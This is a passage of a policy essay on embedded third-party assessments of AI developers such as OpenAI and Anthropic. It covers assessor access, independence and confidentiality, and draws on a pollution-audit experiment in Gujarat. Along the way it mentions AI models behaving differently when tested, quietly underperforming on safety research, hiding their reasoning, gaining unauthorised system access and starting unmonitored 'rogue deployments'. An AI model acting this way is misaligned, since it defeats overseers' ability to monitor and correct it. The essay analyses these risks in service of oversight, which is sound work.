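The developers' case also rests on a view of what assessors are for. The Frontier Model Forum, as Hurel and colleagues summarise its position, gives them three functions: confirming that a developer's own evaluations are sound, testing its claims with independent methods, and adding skills or staff that the developer lacks. All three complement internal work rather than replace it. It seems to follow that an assessor should get only the records its particular task requires, since every additional record adds risk. This is sensible for rerunning a known test but works badly for finding something the developer has missed, because nobody can say in advance which record will reveal it.

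Secure rooms and company devices can give assessors broad access without letting records leave the building. Charnock and colleagues describe measures that other industries use routinely, such as on-site reading rooms, escorts, background checks, temporary accounts that expire automatically, and logs of every file a visitor opens. They think these measures can probably deal with most of the risk. OpenAI's arrangements are similar. Apollo's team works on OpenAI's equipment, and a record must be kept of its formal conversations with staff, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

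These arrangements can weaken the assessment. The developer can infer what an assessor suspects from a log of the files the assessor opens, and an engineer may be less frank when there is a record of the conversation. The developer could reduce the first problem by keeping the log from the teams under examination and letting its security staff open it only if they suspect a leak.

### What OpenAI agreed to show

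OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 give its four assessors quite different access.

| Assessor | Question | What it may see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would anyone notice? | Relevant code and data, checkpoints, training runs with reasoning and rewards, monitoring systems | Agreed claims, models and periods only; OpenAI selects the staff it can talk to |
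| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | One run |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's alignment tests, and what do they miss? | A handful of models, raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents | OpenAI decides on any further request |
| Goodfire | What is happening inside models during training? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Few published details; mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

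Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. According to the terms quoted by thezvi, METR sets its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected and can keep revising its searches and experiments. Transluce can bring some of its own tools. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, but Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. If a dispute over access goes badly, Transluce can take it to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

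These terms go well beyond an interface and a questionnaire, but they are not the "employee-like access" that Altman promised, as Transluce said when it announced its pilot. OpenAI defends them by saying that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it has to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurance, said that assessors were getting the sensitive tools and models that matter most for key safety claims.

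Her argument would be stronger if everyone already knew which claims and tools those were. An ordinary employee also doesn't see everything, so "employee-like" needs a definition. METR gave a reasonable one in October, in a passage Mother Jones quotes, saying that assessors would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. An employee investigating whether agents had misbehaved inside OpenAI could presumably message any colleague and search old discussions on Slack. Apollo can talk to approved staff and suggest others, but it doesn't have access to Slack.

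Staff may also be reluctant to talk. OpenAI recently fired three employees who worked on safety, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, an engineer who knows about a gap in monitoring might now hesitate to mention it to a visiting assessor.

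The dispute over access became public in early December. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports both sides. Alex Meinke of Apollo said that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access and was disappointed that Meinke had gone public while the two sides were still talking. He said that the assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, along with its transcripts, its monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. According to Infobae, neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell exactly where the limit lies.

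The run that Chen described sounds like the one METR is to study. Studying it is a good way to find out whether training encouraged subversion. But Apollo also agreed to assess whether models had attempted subversion during internal use, and records from one training run can't settle that, however many there are. Nightingale concluded in a memo that the access was insufficient for the claims in Apollo's remit, and expected that Apollo would have to report that it could reach no conclusion. If the scope stays as Meinke described it, Nightingale is probably right, at least about the claim on internal use.

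The agreements with Apollo, METR and Transluce belong at AAL-1 on the scale that Brundage and colleagues proposed. (Goodfire's work is mostly a service to OpenAI, so it is hard to place.) The assessors see far more non-public material than most of their predecessors did, which is an argument for AAL-2, but an AAL-2 audit also relies less on the company's statements and assesses the company as a whole. OpenAI chose the run that METR will examine, so readers have to trust OpenAI that other runs are no worse. Transluce will study a selection of tests. Apollo's plan, as announced in November, came closest to AAL-2 because it covered training, testing and internal use, but it loses that advantage if the scope shrinks to one run.

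Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors," in which an assessor examines one part of a company and draws a conclusion about all of it. Assessors can avoid this error by drawing conclusions only about what they were able to examine, and Transluce and METR may well produce excellent AAL-1 findings this way. The monitoring claim needs at least AAL-2. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is probably closer to that level, though much depends on what METR's six people can find out about the rest of the company.

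OpenAI could give assessors deeper access without opening everything. For example, it could give METR a complete list of its large training runs and let METR pick one to examine. OpenAI has said it intends to show Transluce how test results inform decisions to release models, in a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027. That would be the first look at governance under these agreements. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cautions that such programmes may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

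### When AI models do the reading

Even full access is of limited use to an assessor who receives more than it can read. Six people with four months can't read a million agent transcripts, so they will have AI models read most of them, as the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack did. The assessor will then miss whatever those models overlook. Running the same model twice may not help much, because the second run is likely to miss the same things.

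Some of these faults are ordinary mistakes, but a model's work may also depend on how it interprets its situation. UA.News mentions earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI, which showed that models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. So a model that reads transcripts carefully in a trial might read them less carefully afterwards.

Suppose a model quietly put less effort into safety research than into other work. Assessment is safety research by almost any definition, so an assessor who tried out the model on ordinary programming would overestimate how well it would do on assessment work.

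The thorough assessor in the earlier example caught 90% of flawed developers, and a clean report from it left a 2.7% chance of a serious flaw. If it handed its reading to such a model and caught only 60% as a result, that chance would rise to 10%.

As a precaution, an assessor can give its AI reader the same transcripts under different descriptions of the job and see whether the results change. It can also use models from more than one developer, although this may be difficult on OpenAI's premises, since OpenAI is unlikely to want its training transcripts sent to a competitor's model. People can reread some of the transcripts the AI reader cleared, but this works poorly for rare events. If 10 of 100,000 transcripts show serious misbehaviour and the AI reader clears them all, a person who rereads 300 at random has only about a 3% chance of finding one. Planting known examples of misbehaviour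 among the transcripts is a better check, if the AI reader can't tell them from the real ones.

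## Independence of the assessor

An assessor that has found forty unmonitored agents still has to decide whether to publish the number. The fourth premise was that it would. Most assessors probably want to, but they can lose a contract, access to the next model or the goodwill of people they know if they report bad news. An assessor is independent to the extent that it can report bad news without such losses. It can be independent in one respect and still depend heavily on the developer in another.

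### Five kinds of dependence

Most of an assessor's dependence on a developer shows in who selects the assessor, who pays it, who sets the scope of the work, who can end the work, and who controls the assessor's future access and its staff's careers.

A developer that selects its assessor can pick a lenient one. If it pays the assessor, it can stop paying. A developer that sets the scope can steer the assessor away from a team whose agents run unmonitored, and one that can end the work can stop an investigation that is going badly for it. Even a developer with none of these powers may decide whether the assessor is invited back for later assessments.

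METR takes about as little money from AI developers as anyone in the field. But, as NPR reported, it has disclosed that its work with non-public models and its free use of AI products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". It works from a research centre that also hosts some developers' staff, and some people who worked directly on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies.

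Accenture has nearly the opposite problem. It could survive without access to Anthropic's models, but it has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its tools to other companies. A damning report by Accenture's evaluators could therefore hurt sales in another part of the firm. According to NPR, neither company's press release mentioned the potential conflict.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, was free to comment on its working conditions but could not change them. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with the Astra model before release. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and then received only four days, which it disclosed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures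 Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether such dependence changes what auditors report comes from a two-year experiment on industrial pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

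Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its air emissions and waste water. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But a proper audit at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, and plants paid an average of about 24,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

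The researchers randomly assigned about half of all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to new rules. A lottery chose each plant's auditor, and a central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

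Towards the end, the colleges also checked a sample of the plants that were under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for particles in the air, but the colleges found 59% above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

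The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. The share of violations that auditors hid fell from roughly two-thirds to roughly one in seven. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when working under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come only from attracting more honest firms.

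About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from accurate reports because the regulator mostly reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks the average reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The evidence that plants became cleaner is therefore weaker than the evidence that reporting became more honest.

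Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they could not measure the effect of each one. Reported pollution did jump by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The researchers doubted that higher pay would have achieved much without back-checks, because auditors could have kept the extra money or passed some of it back to the plants.

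### What carries over to AI

There is no sign that AI assessors invent results, as many auditors in Gujarat did, and many AI assessors chose this work because they worry about AI. But the Gujarat experiment is a reason not to rely on an assessor's character or reputation alone, since the same firm could be fairly honest at one factory and misleading at another.

Assigning assessors by lottery would be harder in AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, all certified to take the same standard measurements. The few dozen organisations that assess AI have different specialities, and a biology laboratory would be poorly suited to examining job logs. An assessor may also need months to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggested that assignments should last longer than a year where auditors have this kind of learning to do at the start.

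Developers can also turn assessors away. In Gujarat, the authorities could close a plant and cut off its water and electricity if it submitted no audit, though about three in ten plants in the study still submitted none in a given year. AI developers face no comparable threat. A central pool could pay METR's salaries but couldn't get its staff into OpenAI's offices, and access matters more to METR than a fee.

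Back-checks would be easier to adopt, at least for findings that a second team can reproduce. If an assessor had compared 300 agents from the job logs with the monitor's list, another organisation could repeat 60 of those comparisons without warning. This would work less well for judging whether a transcript shows a model trying to deceive someone, because two careful assessors might disagree, but readers of the report would benefit from knowing how often they did. Developers would have to admit a second team, but it would need only a small sample of the records.

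### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, is the most ambitious AI assessment so far to cover several developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and the developer decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report on all four.

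METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust. It expected rogue deployments to become considerably harder to stop in the following months.

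The developers had no right to approve the public report. This made METR more independent than it had been under some earlier agreements, which required it to submit reports for approval. METR sent the developers a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

The developers had considerable power in other respects. Any of them could leave without METR telling the public, until it approved the use of its non-public information. This recreates the problem of unannounced assessments. If a fifth developer had joined and left after an alarming private report, the public would still have seen only the same four names.

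METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had influenced the design of the pilot and smaller judgement calls. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

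METR gave leaving out claims it couldn't defend as an example of how its relationships with developers affected its work. An assessor should leave out such claims, but because of these relationships, METR may have held unflattering claims to a stricter standard than flattering ones. Readers can't check this because they don't know what METR left out.

Without these concessions there would probably have been no assessment. In February 2026 no law required developers to take part, and the public pledges of employee-like access came seven months later. A developer might not have joined if it could not leave quietly. The public learned more about the internal use of AI than it would have if all four developers had refused, so METR was right to go ahead.

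But the reply does not make the findings more reliable. However good METR's reasons for letting developers withdraw without public notice, readers still have to allow for that option. The argument for offering it is also weaker now, because a developer that has publicly promised to admit assessors would find it harder to refuse them. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, and could use it to test whether developers will accept a public notice if they withdraw.

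The report offers some support for the fourth premise, because METR published an unwelcome conclusion about companies on which it depends. But the conclusion covered four developers, which made it less embarrassing for each of them. A finding that one company's monitoring was much worse than its competitors' would have been a harder test of METR's independence. METR has, though, criticised a single developer by name in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. METR's openness about its compromises also makes it harder to compare with other assessors, since one that made the same compromises without disclosing them would look more independent.

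The table compares METR's position with that of the auditors in Gujarat.

| Question | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | METR's Frontier Risk Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the assessor? | The plant | A lottery | Each developer, by agreeing to take part |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central pool | METR's donors; developers supply the models |
| Who sets the scope? | The scheme's rules | The scheme's rules | METR, within what developers agree to share |
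| Who can end the work? | The plant, by hiring someone else | Not the plant | Any developer, without public notice |
| Who controls future work? | The plants | Whoever runs the lottery | The developers |

METR does better than the old Gujarat auditors only on payment. The plants could not narrow the scope of an audit, whereas METR could examine only what developers agreed to share. On the other three questions, METR is closer to the old auditors than to the auditors under the new rules.

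### Donors, colleagues and future jobs

An assessor's donors can have interests too. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* says that METR announced $71 million in new commitments over six months. It also relays, without verifying, a claim by Substack writer Kevin Bass that some of METR's support ultimately comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who had invested in Anthropic. Moskovitz said that his Anthropic shares were entirely in his foundation and brought him no personal benefit. The head of Coefficient Giving, one of the grantmakers Bass named, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to that organisation.

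None of this shows that a donor has influenced a METR finding. A foundation with Anthropic shares has more to give away when Anthropic prospers, but a donor who fears AI might prefer an alarming report. Assessors could help readers judge these incentives by publishing their large donors' stakes in AI companies.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) says that AEF-1 does not require this, and argues that the standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He imagines an evaluator whose sister offers him a job at the company he is assessing, with shares and four times his current salary. The evaluator also worries that the company will not invite him back if his report is critical, and he writes a favourable one.

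An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), criticised the revolving door between assessors, charities and AI companies. Barring such moves entirely would leave few people to do the work. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised.

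Bak-Coleman's objection is strongest when applied to assessors who hope to work for the company they are assessing. A former OpenAI employee may feel some loyalty to old colleagues, but also knows where the company keeps its logs. An assessor who hopes to work there next year has as much reason to be lenient and may not have that knowledge.

### The letter of minimum conditions

On 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, more than 100 people published an open letter through the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum is the association of assessors behind AEF-1. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and set out five conditions:

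- Developers should not own or govern their evaluators, have other significant commercial business with them, or make any reward depend on their findings. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest.
- Developers should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and be able to speak directly to the company's board.
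- Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, including through lawsuits, and evaluators should have funding that would survive such findings.
- Evaluators should have access equivalent to that of the company's own highly privileged employees, and be able to talk candidly and one to one with relevant staff.

Accenture appears to fail the condition about other commercial business. OpenAI has admitted several organisations with different expertise but falls well short on access. For example, Boise State Public Radio reported that if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's staff, OpenAI's agreement with Apollo requires them to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer would therefore have little reason to approach Apollo discreetly about a gap in monitoring.

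The letter's five conditions don't cover who should choose the evaluators or whether a developer may end an assessment early. Duflo and colleagues' lottery would have gone further on selection, and METR's silent exit doesn't clearly violate any of the conditions. The signatories called their list incomplete and wanted stronger, enforceable standards. Many of them run or work for organisations that carry out assessments, so they have relevant experience but also an interest in the terms.

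### The dismissals at OpenAI

The letter asks developers not to retaliate against evaluators but doesn't mention employees who help them. Within about two weeks, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on safety, and two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

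Korbak, METR's main contact at OpenAI for that work, wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what agents think.

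Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The three dismissed researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang thought the remaining staff would take the dismissals as a warning that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

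OpenAI rejected this account. In a statement quoted in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described in their letter. It said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns and encouraged critical debate. It usually kept employment matters private and gave no further details.

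The public has no good way to decide between these accounts. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't properly publish, and people can mishandle information while doing valuable safety work. But an accusation without details is very hard to rebut. The former employees feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November.

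Whoever is right, an engineer who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't know how to avoid doing the same. Without discussing the three cases, OpenAI could make it safer for employees to talk to assessors. It could publish rules on what employees may tell an assessor, promise not to punish anyone who follows them, and let someone outside management review any dismissal connected with an assessment.

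### Making assessors more independent

Pooled funding would help commercial assessors most. Developers could pay into a common fund according to their size, and the fund could keep paying an assessor after an unflattering report. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. A simpler safeguard is payment in advance, which New York's attorney general negotiated with credit rating agencies in 2008. Neither arrangement would help assessors get access, and whoever ran the fund would have considerable power over them.

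Having a third party assign assessors would address selection more directly. There are too few assessors for a practical lottery among all of them, but a public body could choose from two or three qualified teams for each question. It could appoint the team for a fixed term, which the developer could not cut short without a published reason. Developers might agree to this voluntarily while public pressure is high. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that experts were concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI were choosing their own assessors. A binding version would need a law requiring developers to admit whoever the body appointed.

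*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, which would make gaps in monitoring harder to hide. They would also give assessors years to become friends with the people they assess, which could weaken their independence. Replacing the team every two or three years could reduce this risk, and some overlap between teams would probably preserve most of what the outgoing team had learned.

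OpenAI's protocols for its pilots include cooling-off periods, which restrict moves between assessors and developers. A sensible rule would be stricter about future jobs than past ones. Assessors would not discuss employment with a developer during an assessment or join it for a year afterwards. Former employees could assess their old company after disclosing the connection, but could not assess their own past work. The rule would keep some assessors from taking well-paid jobs, so it might make hiring even harder unless their employers raised salaries.

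Reuters describes another restriction under discussion, which would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but make assessors less independent, because an assessor working with four developers can risk offending one much more easily than an assessor working with only one. Separate teams within the same organisation, with no access to each other's records, would protect the secrets with less loss of independence.

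Accreditation would let an outside body decide who is competent and independent enough to assess developers. It achieved little by itself in Gujarat, where certified auditors filed the false reports despite the threat of losing their certificates. In a field this small and new, strict requirements could also protect existing assessors from competition. Accreditation would be more useful if the accrediting body also inspected the assessors' work.

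American accounting has had such a body since 2002, when Congress responded to a series of accounting scandals by putting the auditors of public companies under a nonprofit corporation that decides who may audit, investigates auditors and sets fines. An equivalent for AI could reopen a random sample of assessments, examine the assessor's notes under the same security rules, and repeat some of the tests. It could also ask why an unflattering claim disappeared between two drafts, which readers of METR's report had no way to do. To avoid depending on the people it inspects, it would need its own funding and some staff from fields such as accounting and nuclear safety. Those staff could check whether an assessor followed its plan even if they couldn't judge every result.

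## What may be kept confidential and who decides

Even an assessor with secure funding and nothing to fear from the developer will leave things out of its report. If it has found forty unmonitored agents, it should probably publish the number but withhold the command that launched them, because someone could use the command to launch more. The second premise was that some of the evidence is rightly confidential. Most people would accept that in general, but a developer can use this premise to defend almost any cut unless someone asks which reason for confidentiality applies to each record, and who decides when the developer and the assessor disagree.

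### Five grounds for secrecy

Developers have five reasonable grounds for withholding a record: it might help attackers, contain a trade secret, identify someone, contain legal advice or be part of an open investigation.

A developer has good reason to keep details that would help attackers from the public, such as the wording of a prompt that defeats a safeguard or the way an agent can escape its monitor. That reason usually lasts only until the developer fixes the flaw, and it does not justify withholding the details from the assessor testing the safeguard. Security researchers commonly give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Instructions for making a biological weapon should stay secret indefinitely, because no fix would make them safe to publish. Developers also train models on text from the internet, so a detailed public description of a monitor could teach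 a future model to evade it. METR ended its October 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report with a canary string, a unique code that helps developers find a document and remove it from training data. These dangers do not justify hiding that a flaw existed or how long it went unfixed.

American law treats information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Training methods, model designs and release dates can qualify. The developer has to keep them from competitors, and therefore from the public, but it can show them to an assessor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. In a contract excerpt published in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the duty of confidentiality ends after two years for most information but continues for a trade secret as long as it remains one.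 AI methods age quickly, so a fixed term for trade secrets would make more sense, and the developer could renew it by explaining what a competitor would still gain. The number of agents that ran unmonitored is not a trade secret, because although it may embarrass the company, no competitor could use it to build a better model.

Records of what agents did for customers can contain personal data, such as names, passwords and medical questions. An assessor can usually work from a version without the names, and the public needs only totals and anonymised examples. Personal data should stay confidential for as long as someone could identify the person from it. A junior engineer who switched off a monitor has a stronger claim to confidentiality than the executive who approved the decision, because the public has a legitimate interest in what senior people decide. Some of the most important transcripts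 contain no personal data, because the agents were working on the company's own experiments.

Legal privilege protects confidential communications in which a client seeks a lawyer's advice. It applies against regulators as well as the public, and lasts until the client gives it up. Developers hesitate to show privileged documents to assessors because doing so can forfeit the privilege. Privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so a company can't make its monitoring logs privileged by sending them to a lawyer. But if its lawyers run the whole investigation of an incident, the only written account might be a privileged memo. An assessor with access to the logs can still write a separate account from them.

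An open investigation justifies secrecy for a shorter time. Early publication can warn a suspect or let witnesses adjust their stories, so investigators may need to keep details from the public and from anyone under suspicion. But a developer decides when its own internal investigations end, and could leave one open for years. It should therefore have to renew its request for secrecy every few months, and the assessor should normally be free to mention that the investigation exists.

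Apart from legal advice, these are mostly reasons not to publish a record. They are poor reasons to withhold it from an assessor who can protect it, but developers doubt that assessors can do so.

### The developers' case

Reuters reported in October 2026 that AI companies in negotiations that autumn worried that embedded assessors could take proprietary information to rivals. The worry is reasonable because some of a developer's most valuable secrets, such as a single change that doubles the efficiency of training, are short enough to remember. Anthropic and OpenAI were also seeking trillion-dollar valuations ahead of possible stock-market listings, and no nonprofit could compensate them for a serious leak. Technology companies typically forbid the firms they work with from sharing confidential information without consent, so developers can fairly ask why assessors should get different terms.

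Assessors have also had security lapses. METR (2026) described two of its own. In one, in March 2026, an attacker found an app that a METR researcher was running on a personal cloud server, where a bug had silently disabled the login. The attacker got an AI agent on the server to reveal a key to METR's account, then used about $600,000 in computing credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own evaluations use so much computing and partly because the developer had supplied the credits for free. The key gave access only to public models.

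The second lapse came closer to exposing secrets. In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. Around the same time, METR mistakenly left a way into a database of unpublished evaluation results. The database contained some restricted data about models, though it should have held nothing sensitive. An independent researcher reported the bug, and METR believes the attackers never discovered it. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones.

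Powerful models can do damage in an outsider's hands even if nobody steals anything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and traces them to a misconfiguration in an outside party's test environment. OpenAI (2026) announced in August that two testing partners had reported model activity beyond the intended limits of their tests. According to Tom's Hardware, unauthorised users also reached Claude Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model, through a chain of breaches in third-party tools.

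Developers also want to check facts before publication. OpenAI, for example, reviews assessors' publications for accuracy as well as confidentiality. An outsider can easily misread an internal log, for instance by counting an agent twice because it restarted under another name. Since assessments are voluntary, a developer that expects an assessment to expose its secrets will choose a more discreet assessor or decline to be assessed.

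These concerns make a strong case for controlling where the records go, but a much weaker one for controlling what the assessor publishes. If METR's servers aren't secure enough, the records can stay on the developer's devices. If an assessor has miscounted, the developer can point out the mistake, and publish a rebuttal if the assessor won't correct it. Neither problem requires giving the developer a veto over publication. The risk of driving developers away may still justify accepting poor terms for now, as with the silent exit that METR offered them, provided the assessor can tell readers what the terms were.

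Assessors can also do much to protect confidential information. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and tells only the researchers directly involved which non-public model they are testing. It gives each such model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". New staff practise answering awkward questions, and METR warns them in its policy that even confirming it has no access to something can reveal information.

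These precautions can keep useful information from the public. Under the policy, METR's staff should rely on public information when they comment on developers and, outside official communications, avoid blanket statements. So an employee who knew from confidential records that one company was far more careless than its competitors could not say so publicly unless METR put it in a report.

### When the secret is the evidence

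A safety finding sometimes depends on the fact a competitor would most like to know. A person who knew of past dealings with developers told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

METR's October 2025 review of a pilot report by Anthropic is a good example. In the report, Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage, partly because Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. To support this, Anthropic estimated how much "effective compute" had increased between the two. Effective compute is the computing power a developer would need to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. It reflects better methods as well as more computing power, so competitors could learn something from the estimate about how good Anthropic's methods were.

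METR saw the estimate and recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had cut. The final report said that Anthropic had shared the estimate and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4 with METR, but it included neither. METR thought this was appropriate, although it considered these the only redactions material to its assessment. METR also disclosed that it could not directly verify the estimates.

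Readers therefore knew that METR had seen an important number, had not been able to check it, and still agreed that the risk was low. This is far better than an unexplained gap. But Anthropic and METR could probably have published more. Suppose the estimate was a fourfold increase, and METR would have begun to worry at tenfold. Publishing "less than tenfold" would have supported the finding without telling competitors very much. Anthropic could also have promised to publish the exact figure after two years, when it would be less useful to competitors.

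A summary of a confidential record can also convey bad news. Anthropic at first told METR that it had put only negligible training pressure on the models' written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for suspicious reasoning may learn to hide it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. METR couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to its questionnaire, but it told readers that Anthropic had reported some such pressure in them.

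In November 2026, Anthropic removed details from METR's report on the speed of Anthropic's research, saying they could help other companies go faster. If that is right, publishing the evidence of a risk could increase the risk, and even a summary of the details might help a competitor. But Anthropic also has a financial interest in believing this, so it shouldn't be the only judge. A government institute or a second assessor could read the removed passages and publish whether it agreed with METR's conclusion and with the decision to remove them.

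### Who has the last word

Publication terms matter most when the developer wants to remove a passage and the assessor wants to keep it. The table ranks five kinds of terms by how much control they give the developer, from most to least.

| Publication terms | Who has the last word | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer approves the whole text | The developer, on everything | METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 |
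| Developer redacts, and the assessor may not mention it | The developer, on the details and on whether readers learn of the cuts | METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI, summer 2026 |
| Developer redacts, and the assessor states whether the cuts were material | The developer on the details, the assessor on the statement | METR's comments on Anthropic's pilot report, October 2025 |
| Developer may not redact only because a finding is unfavourable | The developer on the details, if it has another reason | Apollo's assessment at OpenAI, announced November 2026 |
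| A neutral third party settles disputed redactions | The third party | None of these assessments |

Some assessments do not let the developer redact anything. In a July 2025 survey of AI companies, the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed two such arrangements. The outside evaluator can be free to publish once the model is released, or the company can promise in advance to print the evaluator's report unredacted in its model card. These arrangements suit tests of a finished model better than an examination of internal logs.

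The developer has the most power when it must approve the whole text. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the evaluation. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 also require assessors to get written approval before publishing anything. The excerpts count the assessor's own work product and the terms of the agreement as confidential, so an assessor who couldn't publish might not be free to explain why. A model no longer counts as non-public once OpenAI releases it, which helps assessors of released models. But the monitoring claim is largely about agents that run on models the public may never get. Transluce, for example, will not be able to publish its results on OpenAI's internal-only models, according to thezvi.

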